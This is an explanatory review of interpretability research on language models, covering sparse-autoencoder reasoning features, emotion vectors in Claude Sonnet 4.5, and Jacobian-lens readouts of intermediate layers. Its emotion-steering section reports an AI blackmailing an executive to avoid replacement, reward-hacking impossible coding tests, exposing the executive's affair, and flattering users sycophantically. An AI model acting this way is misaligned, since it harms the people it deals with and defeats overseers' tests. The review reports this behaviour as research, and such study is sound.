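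Suppose a reasoning passage adds a cue of length 1 along one direction and varied content of length 1 spread at random over 100 other directions, about 0.1 along each. With λ = 0.4, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8, which is 64% of its squared length. Only about five of the content directions exceed 0.2, and together they keep about 1% of the content's squared length. Ma and colleagues prove that this share falls exponentially as the number of directions grows. They also prove a similar result for top-k SAEs, where a fixed number of active features can hold only a small part of content spread over many directions.

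The proof assumes that the cue has a stable direction and that the reasoning does not. If backtracking also had a stable direction, the same formula would preserve it as easily as it preserves the cue. The argument explains how an SAE could miss reasoning, but whether reasoning is spread out this way is an empirical question. Ma's team presents the theory only as motivation for the experiments.

### Counterexamples and paraphrases

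Ma and colleagues also tested up to 20 features per configuration that had not responded to inserted words. For each feature, they gave Gemini 3 Pro the passages that activated it most strongly and had the model guess what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote ordinary text that fitted the guess, and reworded the reasoning passages while trying to preserve their meaning. Ordinary text counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature at more than half its maximum on the reasoning samples, and a paraphrase succeeded if activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to produce three of each.

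None of the 248 features in the main configurations or the 126 in the other eight configurations qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. One feature in Gemma 3 4B was active on reasoning that broke a task into parts, but also on a passage about packing china, where someone wraps the plates "separately" and the cups "individually". Another was active where a model planned how to take 4 stickers from 7, starting with "Initially, I need to examine the provided numbers." When Gemini rewrote this as a plain description of the subtraction, the feature did not activate.

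"Reasoning feature" is clearly too broad a name for either feature, but it is less clear that the examples meet the test's requirements. Someone working out how to pack china step by step is arguably reasoning, and the new version of the sticker problem keeps the arithmetic but drops the planning. A feature for planning the next step could correctly be active on the china passage and inactive on the rewritten problem, and it would still fail the test.

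Gemini also produced the guess, the counterexamples and the final verdict, so an early mistake could affect all three. Because every feature failed, these results can't show that the test would recognise a genuine reasoning feature. Running it on a feature already known to play a role in reasoning would help check this.

Ma and colleagues also ran a small steering study with the three highest-ranked features in one configuration of Gemma 3 12B. Accuracy on AIME 2024 stayed at 26.7% with one feature and fell to 20% and 10% with the others. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. Their abstract calls these changes "minimal", which is wrong for GPQA. The lowest GPQA score is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the steering probably stopped the model from giving valid answers. The study is therefore weak evidence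 about whether the features represent reasoning.

### How far the conclusion reaches

The study did not directly test the positive claims. Ma and colleagues used Galichin's SAE for one model, but chose their own features from it by Cohen's *d* instead of testing Galichin's 46. They also did not test Venhoff's directions, which are not SAE features. There is also separate evidence that ReasonScore is imprecise. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) found that only 33% and 27% of the features ReasonScore selected in two models could control a reasoning strategy such as backtracking. Choosing features by the words they make more likely raised this to 61% and 52%. This method is useful for steering, but it relies on vocabulary even more explicitly than ReasonScore does.

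Ma and colleagues show that a large contrast is poor evidence that a single SAE feature represents reasoning. They acknowledge that a feature might mix cue words with some aspect of reasoning, or that the relevant information might be spread over many features or stored nonlinearly. Their passages were at most 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for an argument with several steps.

A model could also reason well without any general feature for reasoning. In the arithmetic example from Claude Opus 4.5, the model needed to represent 21 and 42 to reach 49, but it didn't need another feature to mark the calculation as reasoning. Intervening on specific intermediate values like these tests more directly whether a model works through a problem internally.

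### Groups of features and concept graphs

If reasoning is spread over many features, studying how features interact might avoid the objection. Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, trained small SAEs on GPT-2 Medium's activations for three sets of reasoning questions. For each set, they took the 64 most frequently active features and fitted linear equations that predict each feature's strength from the others. The equations give a graph in which an arrow between two features is supposed to mean that the first influences the second.

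The researchers' main test compares the effects of removing well-connected features and random ones. Removing a well-connected feature had 5.7 times the effect on average, compared with a ratio of about 1 for a random baseline. But they calculated these effects from the fitted equations and did not run GPT-2 with the features removed. Many of the random features had no outgoing arrows, and such features have no effect by definition, so the well-connected features were almost certain to have a larger average effect.

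The graph also provides little evidence about stepwise reasoning, because Meherab and colleagues averaged the activations over each whole prompt, which loses the order of any steps. A probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but they acknowledge that it may have relied on the format of the prompts. If the features are cue detectors, an arrow between two of them may reflect only that the cues tend to occur together, as "first" and "then" do.

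A group of features could meet the three criteria where single features fail, but researchers would have to test the whole group with the same inserted words and paraphrases, and then intervene on the language model itself. Ma's theory suggests that the group should not come from an SAE, because an SAE would discard most of the varied content. A probe on the raw activations avoids this loss, but it could learn to rely on the word "wait" just as easily.

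## Finding a named concept by contrast, with emotions as the case

Researchers who already know which concept they want can find it without a dictionary of features. They run a model on texts that contain the concept and texts that don't, then compare the activations. Venhoff and colleagues found their direction for backtracking this way, and other teams have done the same for dispositions such as sycophancy. One of the most detailed studies of this kind concerns emotions.

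### Subtracting one average from another

The calculation is short:

direction = average activation over texts with the concept − average activation over texts without it

The result is a difference-in-means vector. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and two stories about a desperate character give (5, 2) and (3, 4), which average to (4, 3). Two stories about other characters give (1, 3) and (1, −1), which average to (1, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, 2), the direction for desperation. It works like any other direction for reading and steering.

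Averaging cancels whatever varies independently of the concept, such as characters' names, but keeps anything that regularly accompanies the concept. If the second number measures how much dialogue a text contains, and desperate characters happen to talk more, then (3, 2) mixes desperation with dialogue, and a cheerful conversation would score as slightly desperate.

One remedy is to run the model on texts without any emotion and find the directions along which those activations vary most, known as principal components. If the emotionless texts differ mainly in how much dialogue they contain, their top component is (0, 1). Subtracting the part of the direction that lies along it leaves (3, 2) − 2 × (0, 1) = (3, 0). With several components *p₁* to *p_K*, each of length 1, the general formula is

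cleaned *v* = *v* − (*v* · *p₁*)*p₁* − … − (*v* · *p_K*)*p_K*

This only removes confounds that vary in the neutral texts. It also removes any part of the concept that lies along the same components.

### From 205,200 stories to 171 vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice. Claude wrote 12 one-paragraph stories for each pair of emotion and topic, 205,200 in all. The researchers told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting. They read ten stories for each of 30 emotions to check that the stories conveyed the intended emotion.

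They then ran the stories back through Claude and averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion is the average over its 1,200 stories minus the average over all emotions. The stories for each emotion cover the same 100 topics, so the topic can't distinguish one emotion from another. Subtracting the overall average also removes whatever all 171 emotions share, so the vectors represent how emotions differ, not what makes a text emotional.

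Claude wrote the neutral texts, which were emotionless dialogues between a person and an AI assistant. The team removed enough of the dialogues' principal components to account for half of the variance. The main results also held without this step. Most of the analyses use a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

### Tests on new texts

Sofroniew and colleagues ran Claude on a large collection of new documents, because strong activation on the stories used to derive the vectors would prove little. They found that the passages with the highest activation illustrated the right emotion. The logit lens, which projects the vectors onto the vocabulary, also gave sensible words, such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" for "desperate".

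A harder test used twelve user messages that suggest an emotion without naming it. In one, the user has been unemployed for 18 months and has just received an eviction notice; in another, the user's dog of fourteen years has died. The team measured activations at the colon after "Assistant", just before Claude's reply, and the intended emotion generally stood out. Activation of "loving" was also high for all twelve messages, which would make sense if activations at the colon reflect the tone of the coming reply as well as the user's situation.

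Even these messages contain words associated with particular emotions, so the researchers also tried changing only a number, as in the template "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that activation of "afraid" rose and activation of "calm" fell as the dose became dangerous.

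Another version of the prompt makes it less likely that the vectors just respond to large numbers. A user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg and wants help getting more. Early layers showed no clear difference at the digit that changes. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, so the difference appeared only after the model had combined the number with its context. The user is cheerful with both doses, so the user's mood can't explain the difference.

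### Effects on stated preferences

To find out whether Claude uses these directions, Sofroniew and colleagues first measured its preferences. They wrote a list of 64 activities and had Claude choose between two at a time, with every pair shown in both orders, for a total of 64 × 63 = 4,032 questions. They took Claude's choice to be whichever of "A" and "B" had the higher score as the next token. From these choices they calculated Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players by their results. "Be trusted with something important to someone" got 2465, formatting data into tables got 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people got 583.

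The team then measured each emotion vector's activation on the words describing each activity. Activities with more "blissful" activation tended to have higher ratings (correlation 0.71), and those with more "hostile" activation tended to have lower ones (correlation −0.74). These correlations alone don't show that the vectors affect the ratings, because Claude might avoid fraud because it is harmful and separately associate it with hostility.

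In the steering test, the researchers added an emotion vector to the words of half the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a steered activity that had been evenly matched with its alternative would now win about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering with a vector closely followed that vector's original correlation with preference (*r* = 0.85).

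Steering probably didn't work only by making certain words more likely, because the team applied the vector to the description of an activity, while the answer was only "A" or "B". For the same reason, the experiment is about how Claude represents the activities and gives little evidence about any mood in which it chooses. The steering was also strong. The vector was half as long as a typical activation at that layer, and the team added it at several layers.

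### Effects on blackmail, reward hacking and sycophancy

The behavioural tests used much weaker steering, at most a tenth of the typical activation length. In the blackmail test, Claude plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from emails that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair. The team used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the final one recognises the scenario as a test so readily that it never blackmails.

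The researchers ran six versions of the prompt 50 times each. Versions that led to more blackmail had higher "desperate" activation and lower "calm" activation, even before Claude began its answer. Six versions are too few for a reliable correlation, so the steering results are more important.

Reward hacking means satisfying a task's measure of success while defeating the task's purpose. The team used seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. In one, Claude had to add up a list of numbers impossibly fast. The test lists were all evenly spaced, so a program could pass by applying a formula instead of adding the numbers. One steered solution checked only ten elements before using the formula, and would have given wrong totals for many other lists.

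The table gives the rates for one blackmail scenario and for the list task, with an added or subtracted vector 5% as long as a typical activation:

| Steering | Blackmail | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| "Desperate" added | 72% | 100% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% | 100% |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" added | 0% | 0% |

It is unclear how far the blackmail figures generalise, because Anthropic gives the 22% blackmail rate as the rate across a suite of scenarios, while the paper gives it for a single one. The reward hacking result has broader support. Across all seven tasks, the rate of reward hacking rose from about 5% with strong steering against "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. For "calm", the same change in steering lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%.

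Adding the "happy" vector and adding the "sad" vector each reduced blackmail, from which Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that positive or negative emotion alone isn't enough to cause it. These reductions may also have occurred because steering in most directions disrupts a plan with several steps. Disruption can't explain the results for "desperate" and "calm", though, since steering with each of those vectors raised the blackmail rate in one direction and lowered it in the other.

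The blackmail rate can also fall while the behaviour gets worse. With a small amount of "angry" added, Claude blackmailed more often. With a large amount, it exposed the affair to the whole company. Doing so gave up Claude's leverage and didn't count as blackmail. Strong steering against "calm" often had the same result.

As with a feature for "wait", steering might change behaviour only because it makes Claude write words like "urgent" first. Steering against "calm" did produce frantic wording, including "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." But in the list task, steering towards "desperate" produced reward hacking with no clearly visible emotion in the text. This suggests that the effect doesn't require frantic wording, although the evidence comes from reading example transcripts, not from measurement. A better test would be to remove emotional words from the reasoning as Claude writes it and check whether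 the hacking continues.

In the sycophancy test, users make claims that are very unlikely to be true, and a good answer disagrees without being harsh. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made Claude more sycophantic, and subtracting it made Claude harsher. One user believed their paintings predict the future. Claude normally suggested coincidence and proposed a test in which the user would paint something specific, seal it and wait. With "loving" added, Claude told the user they might have "extraordinary intuition". The "calm" vector prevents blackmail in another test but increases sycophancy in this one, so adding it isn't a general way to make Claude behave better.

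### An emotion at a token, without a lasting mood

Without steering, the emotion vectors normally rise and fall with the text rather than persisting like a mood. In an unsteered blackmail transcript, "desperate" rises sharply when Claude reads an email from Kyle begging a colleague to keep the affair private. It is high again when Claude, as Alex, reasons about having seven minutes left, and it drops when Claude returns to ordinary emails. The same direction represents Kyle's desperation and Alex's at different tokens, so a monitor that raised an alarm whenever "desperate" was high would also flag Kyle's email.

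Sofroniew and colleagues describe the vectors as local, meaning that they track the emotion relevant to the current text or to what comes next. The team tested eight prompts where the user's emotion differed from the one expected in Claude's reply. Activations at the colon after "Assistant" predicted those in the reply well (*r* = 0.87), and better than activations at the end of the user's message did (*r* = 0.59).

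The model can also retrieve an emotion from earlier text when it becomes relevant again. The researchers wrote sentences in which one person has one emotion and a friend has another, and then mentioned both people again. When a word like "her" referred to the calm friend, "calm" activation started low in the early layers and rose in the later ones. Repeated retrieval of this kind, through attention to earlier text, could explain Claude's consistent tone over a conversation.

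The team also looked directly for a lasting emotional state. They created dialogues in which a speaker has an emotion but hides it or talks about something else, and trained a linear classifier to identify the emotion from activations. It was right 39–83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, versus about 7% for guessing among 15 emotions. But on ordinary documents the classifier's activations were very low, and the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. A lasting state could still exist in a form that a linear classifier doesn't detect.

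*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) takes the study by Sofroniew and colleagues as evidence of emotion concepts, not of complete artificial emotions. They use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour that these concepts help cause and that resembles how a person acts when feeling an emotion. They say explicitly that functional emotions don't imply any experience.

### Confounds from the stories

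Claude wrote the stories, so each vector may include Claude's habits when writing about an emotion. In the five published examples for "nervous", two characters wipe their palms on their jeans, and so does a character in one of the "desperate" stories. Claude was instructed to include physical sensations and body language, which encouraged such details. A vector from these stories could partly represent sweating and a racing heart, but it must also represent something else, because the eviction notice and Tylenol prompts mention neither.

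*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) found signs of this problem in another model, Google's Gemma 2 27B. Hollowell repeated the extraction using 205,200 new stories by Claude, then measured how strongly the resulting vectors activated on 47,274 other documents. For each of 16 fear-related vectors, he collected the 20 passages with the highest activation. These 320 entries had only 72 distinct peaks, and he describes the vectors at their highest activations as acting like one detector for a racing heart.

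The token with the highest activation was also a poor guide to meaning. For 90 of the 171 vectors (53%), it was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". Many of the numbers came from placeholders like "NAME_1", which had replaced people's names in one of the datasets. Random directions peaked on such tokens even more often (66%), so the problem is partly a general feature of extreme activations. Even when a top document contained the emotion word, the activation peaked on that word in only 9 of 148 cases. The surrounding passages mostly fit the emotion, so the vectors are much better at finding emotional passages than at identifying the word responsible.

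### Replications in open models

Much of the independent work concerns how the vectors relate to each other. Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). In Claude, the first principal component of the 171 vectors correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.81, and the second correlated with ratings of arousal at 0.66, across the 45 emotions that had ratings.

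| Study | Model | Stories by | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B | Claude | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |

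van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, report the highest correlation over all layers, which makes their figures somewhat flattering compared with those from a layer fixed in advance. Their design has the advantage of varying the author of the stories. Valence was strong whoever wrote them, including when a model read another model's stories, so it doesn't depend on a model recognising its own style. Arousal was much stronger with Gemma's stories in both models, which makes it partly a property of the texts.

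They also used only nine stories per emotion. If an activation value varies between stories with a standard deviation of 1, its average has a standard error of 0.33 over nine stories and 0.03 over 1,200. This extra noise may have weakened arousal further. When Hollowell recalculated the components from random sets of 27 emotions, the typical correlation with arousal fell to 0.43, and he doesn't count arousal as replicated.

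His Gemma model was a base model, trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant, so emotion vectors with this structure don't require assistant training. Sofroniew and colleagues reached a similar view by applying the same vectors to Claude before and after assistant training. The overall pattern was similar, but training had raised the activation of vectors such as "brooding" and "gloomy" and lowered that of vectors such as "playful" and "enthusiastic".

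The geometry is limited evidence of what a model computes, because simply averaging the words in the stories recovers much of the structure. Hollowell repeated the procedure using only Gemma's starting vectors for each token, before any layer had run. Valence still had a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.99 at the main layer. Arousal had a correlation of only 0.18, so the layers seem to contribute more to it. Sofroniew and colleagues had expected something like this and treated the geometry only as a sanity check.

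The two replications support the claim that other models have similar emotion vectors. Neither included steering, so they don't test whether a "desperate" vector would make those models cheat.

### How models infer an emotion from text

Experiments on emotion inference do include interventions on open models, though for a simpler behaviour. In *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) gave seven Gemma and Llama models 9,870 texts whose writers had reported their own emotions. Each prompt ended with "the emotion implied is:", and the model had to choose among anger, joy, sadness, fear, surprise and disgust. Using existing sparse autoencoders, the team removed features one at a time and selected about 251 per model whose removal mainly affected the score of a single emotion.

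Fear depended on a few features with strong effects, and disgust on more features with weaker ones. Disgust and anger features also tended to be active on the same texts, and copying disgust features from one text into another often changed the answer to "anger" rather than "disgust". This overlap could explain why the models often miss disgust, but the labels may be part of the reason, since someone describing a disgusting experience may well be angry too.

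The team then learned one multiplier for each feature from labelled examples. The average score rose from 0.60 to 0.70 on a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. Steering with whole emotion vectors reached about 0.66 and made several Gemma models considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. The sparse features did better than vectors here, unlike in most comparisons with simpler methods.

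Shu and colleagues also removed texts with words that gave away the label, and accuracy still rose from 0.54 to 0.65. This rules out some shortcuts in the input, but a shortcut in the output remains possible because the answer is itself an emotion word and removing features had its largest effects in the last layers. In Gemma 2 9B, removing features changed fewer than 20% of correct answers at the earliest layers that had them and around 80% at the final layers. A late feature that only makes the word "fear" more likely would pass as a fear feature in this test. The blackmail and preference experiments are less open to this objection because their outcomes aren't emotion words.

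### The reach of a contrast

Subtracting averages always produces a vector, even when two groups of texts differ only by chance, so obtaining a "desperate" vector is not evidence that Claude represents desperation. Evidence from new texts, such as the Tylenol prompts, and from steering together make a fairly strong case that Claude has a direction related to desperation and that its behaviour depends on it.

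The steering results don't establish that "desperate" is the best name. In Gemma, the angle between "afraid" and "scared" is only about 9 degrees, so steering with one is nearly the same as steering with the other. The effect of "desperate" on blackmail may likewise come from something it shares with "panicked" or "trapped". Researchers could test this by removing the shared part and steering with what remains.

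A contrast also finds only the difference that the researchers built into it. Claude has a separate set of directions for the other speaker's emotions, but these couldn't be seen from the story vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues found them by writing dialogues in which the two speakers had different emotions, then grouping the activations by the emotion of whoever wasn't speaking. The new directions were nearly perpendicular to the ones for the current speaker, and they worked the same way whether the speakers were two unnamed people or a human and an assistant.

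## Reading intermediate layers as words

Researchers can also search for many concepts at once by using the model's vocabulary as a list of thousands of candidates. A lens applies some version of the model's final step to an activation from an earlier layer, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers can then rank the tokens for any activation without writing stories or collecting labels.

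### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the final step unchanged to the activation *h* from an earlier layer:

logit lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*h*))

Here norm brings the activation to a standard scale, *W* is the unembedding table, and softmax turns the scores, or logits, into probabilities. The article on Gemma 3 4B used this method to follow "spider" and "eight" through the layers. The method works only if a direction means the same thing in the middle of the model as at the end. This is partly true, because every layer adds to the same running total. But later layers can also move information from one direction to another, and an early activation has more layers ahead of it.

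In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic compared lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one two-hop prompt, the intermediate step was "Mars" and the answer was "red". The logit lens showed both words in the upper layers, but below 58% of the model's depth it gave only unrelated tokens such as "vah" and "valea".

### The tuned lens and the missing step

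The tuned lens corrects each layer's activation before the final step, using a table of weights *A* and a constant vector *b*:

tuned lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*Ah* + *b*))

Researchers train *A* and *b* so that the lens's probabilities match the model's final output as closely as possible, which is the wrong goal for finding intermediates. The final output on the Mars prompt is "red", so training penalises a lens that shows "Mars" at a middle layer. If the early layers indicate only that the answer will be a colour, the best-scoring lens gives the most likely colour at those layers. In the Anthropic comparison, the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the depth onwards. "Mars" appeared in some layers, but only at lower ranks, so someone reading the top tokens would conclude that the model never represented Mars.

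In roughly the first third of the model, the correction hardly depended on the activation. The table *A* left activations almost unchanged, and the improvement over the logit lens came from *b*, which is the same for every input.

### From a small change to a lens

Gurnee and colleagues wanted a correction based on what an activation causes in later layers, not on what tends to accompany it. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes four steps:

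1. Change one number slightly in the activation *h* at layer *ℓ* and position *t*, and measure how much each number in the final vector *z* changes. Dividing the second change by the first gives a rate. The table of these rates for every pair of numbers is called a Jacobian, written ∂*z*/∂*h*.
2. Do this for the final vector at the same position and at every later position, because attention carries information forwards.
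3. Average the tables over all these pairs of positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to the model's training data. This leaves one table, *J*, for each layer.
4. Multiply an activation by *J* and apply the model's usual final step.

As formulas:

*J_ℓ* = average over *t*, *t′* ≥ *t* and prompts of ∂*z_t′* / ∂*h_ℓ,t*

J-lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*J_ℓ h*))

Backpropagation, the calculation that training uses to trace how each value affects the result, gives the exact rates, so nobody has to change the numbers by hand. The logit lens is the special case in which *J* leaves every activation unchanged. For Sonnet 4.5, the team measured *z* at the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

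Here is the calculation for a text of two tokens, with activations of two numbers and a vocabulary of two words. The final step scores "spider" along (1, 0) and "legs" along (0, 1). A change at position 1 can affect both positions and a change at position 2 only its own, so there are three tables to average:

| Change at | Measured at | Effect per unit of first number | Effect per unit of second number |
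|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | Position 1 | (0.3, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.3) |
| Position 1 | Position 2 | (−0.6, 1.2) | (1.2, −0.6) |
| Position 2 | Position 2 | (0.3, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.3) |
| Average | | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

On average, the later layers swap the two numbers. An activation of (1, 3) becomes (3, 1), which gives "spider" a score of 3 and "legs" a score of 1. If we leave out normalisation, softmax turns these scores into 88% and 12%. The logit lens would decode (1, 3) directly and rank the two words in the wrong order.

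At this layer, the J-lens vector for "spider" points along (0, 1). Every token in the vocabulary has one J-lens vector per layer. Apart from normalisation, a token's score is the dot product of its vector and the activation.

The averaging matters as much as the Jacobian. In the prompt about the animal that spins webs, slightly strengthening "spider" would also make "8" more likely. This effect should nearly vanish in the average because few ordinary texts ask about a spider's legs. The effect on the word "spider" itself remains because it occurs in many contexts.

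### Why output words should reveal intermediate steps

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offers an explanation for why a tool built from a model's effect on its output can find concepts that the model never writes. His explanation appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited from outside experts.

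His example is the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", a model retrieves facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago" before it has processed the words that determine which one it will need. Many later components might use "basketball", so it is efficient to store the concept along one direction that all of them can read. Later layers can use the concept to write the word, among other things, so the direction shows up in the average effect on the output.

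This would also explain why later positions matter. "Basketball" is a poor guess for the token right after "Jordan", but a good guess for one soon afterwards. In Nanda's reading of Anthropic's tests, versions of the J-lens that use only the current position are only slightly better than the logit lens. His explanation also implies that the lens could miss a concept that only one component writes and only one reads, because those two components don't need to use the shared direction.

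Nanda also suggests that the tuned lens does worse because its fitted correction captures whatever usually follows from "basketball" in later layers. A Jacobian measures the effect of a tiny increase, which he thinks is too small to set off further processing, so only the present contents appear. This seems slightly too strong, because the Jacobian is still computed through every later layer and can include an effect on "8" in a question about legs, which the averaging has to remove.

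### Tests with known intermediates

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts, including two-hop questions, arithmetic and rhyming couplets. For each prompt, they knew in advance which intermediate word the model should compute, and that word appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. They chose one position to read in each prompt and recorded the highest rank the word reached in the lens's list at any layer.

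The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-hop questions and word associations but substantial for the other four. The tuned lens came last, and recovered almost nothing on associations and couplets, where the next token was a full stop or a line break. However, the tuned lens was the best of the three at predicting the model's final output and the J-lens was the worst, as expected from how each was made.

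These scores probably understate the J-lens's advantage in earlier layers. A word counts as found if it appears at any layer, so the logit lens gets full credit for a word that it shows only near the end. The J-lens directions also had more effect on the model's output. On two-hop prompts, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate changed the output about twice as much as removing the matching direction from either of the other lenses.

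With real prompts, the reader often doesn't know what to look for. Ten tokens at each of 25 layers and 50 positions make 12,500 entries, so a few suggestive words among them are weak evidence. One of the team's experiments had a useful control for this. They told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", and "orange" was the top token across a range of layers in the middle of "crookedly". Across many such trials, the target concept almost never reached the top at any layer or position if the prompt didn't mention it.

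But just mentioning the concept in the prompt put it at the top of the readout on most trials, and an explicit instruction to focus on it added only a little. A word may therefore appear in a readout only because it was in the prompt.

### The size of J-space

Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as the set of points that a sum of at most *k* J-lens vectors can reach, each with a strength of zero or more. They usually set *k* to 25 or less. Only this limit makes J-space smaller than the full activation space, since there are more J-lens vectors than dimensions and combinations of them can generally produce any activation. With *k* = 1, J-space is a set of rays from the origin, one per token. With *k* = 2, it also includes the flat wedge between each pair of rays. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in J-space, and the rest of the activation lies outside it.

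To get the figure of 25, the team rebuilt activations from J-lens vectors, adding more until the next one improved the result by less than a random direction would. The median in the middle layers was about 25. That many vectors explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what equally many random directions explained. Almost everything in an activation therefore lies outside J-space. Much of the rest seems to be grammar and bookkeeping, judging by the sparse autoencoder features that don't align with J-lens vectors. The small share inside J-space still matters, since swapping its contents often changes the model's answer to a two-hop question.

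Related words appear together in the readout, so its 25 vectors don't represent 25 separate ideas. When Claude had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the readout already contained "whale", "fish", "ocean" and "submarine". In a further test with lists of 80 words, the team counted a word as present if it was among the top 25 tokens at any layer of the middle band. With unrelated words, only about six of those already read were present at any one comma, and only one or two at any single layer. With words from one category, nearly the whole list was present after the first few items, including words that Claude hadn't reached yet. When a list changed from animals to colours, a single colour displaced most of the animals.

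Claude thus seems to represent the category, which the readout shows as many of its members. The count could also be too low, because it leaves out concepts that have no token of their own. The figure of 25 is best treated as a property of the measuring method. The list experiments are a better guide to how much distinct content J-space holds.

### A band of layers

The team read Sonnet 4.5 at 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them from 0 to 100, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the model. J-space has the properties described here from about layer 38 to layer 92. The sampled layers are about four points apart, so neither boundary can be located more precisely than that.

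Several measurements change near these boundaries. Before layer 38, the scores look much like noise, and no small group of tokens stands out. Between layers 38 and 92, a few tokens score much higher than the rest, and the same top token often persists across neighbouring positions, as one would expect if it represented a topic. After layer 92, the top token is increasingly the one the model is about to write.

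All of these measurements use the J-lens, so the lower boundary could just be the point where the lens starts to work. The lens relies on an average effect, which is a cruder summary when more layers lie between the activation and the output. To check, the team replaced the starting vector for a country's name with a mixture of two countries' vectors, in sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and compared the resulting activations without the lens.

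In the early layers, the activation blended the two countries in roughly the same proportions as the input. From around layer 38, it was close to what one country alone would have produced, and it switched abruptly from one to the other as the input proportions changed. Something in the model changes at about that depth, but the experiment doesn't show that the earlier layers contain nothing the model could put into words. Gurnee and colleagues leave that question open.

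### What "global workspace" means here

Global workspace theory comes from research on human consciousness. It holds that many specialised brain processes run in parallel and outside awareness. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts it to the other processes.

Gurnee and colleagues borrow the functional part of this theory. They consider a set of representations to be like a workspace if the model can report its contents, bring a concept into it on instruction, reason with it silently and use the same content for many different tasks, and if routine processing can proceed without it. Most of their evidence comes from injecting, swapping or removing J-lens vectors. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

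They also looked for signs of broadcasting in the model's weights. Inside the band, the next feed-forward block amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but did not do this for the output directions of single neurons. A small group of attention heads, the units that copy information between positions, also seemed to specialise in J-lens vectors. When the team switched off the top 1% of these heads, 67% of the 25 highest-ranked tokens stayed in the readout at the most affected layers, compared with 86% after switching off the same number of random heads. Claude's next-token prediction changed at only 5% of positions.

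The team does not claim that a language model has the brain structures the theory describes. A transformer has no clearly separate input processors competing for entry, and its forward pass has no equivalent of the looping signals that the brain's workspace is supposed to depend on. The theory also predicts "ignition", a sudden all-or-nothing entry into the workspace, and the team is unsure whether J-space has a true equivalent.

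Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, call the discovery "a landmark in consciousness research". They have a stake in the result because it extends their theory to machines, but they also criticise it. In their first draft, they asked for a test with inputs of graded strength to see whether J-space switches on abruptly. They accept the later experiment with mixed country names as evidence of a quick all-or-none transition. However, a mixed starting vector never occurs in ordinary text, so the model may be correcting a strange input to the nearest familiar one.

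They also consider 25 active concepts high compared with the three or four items that human working memory is usually estimated to hold, though they suspect many of the 25 are redundant. They see the model's lack of recurrent activity as a key difference from the brain, but think several layers in sequence might partly make up for it.

Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, mostly from the research group Eleos AI, distinguish three claims in the same commentary. The weakest is that some representations are unusually accessible to the model, and they find strong support for it. A stronger claim is that these representations form one connected system, with shared mechanisms controlling what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that this system has the structure of the theory's workspace, with separate modules that all receive its contents.

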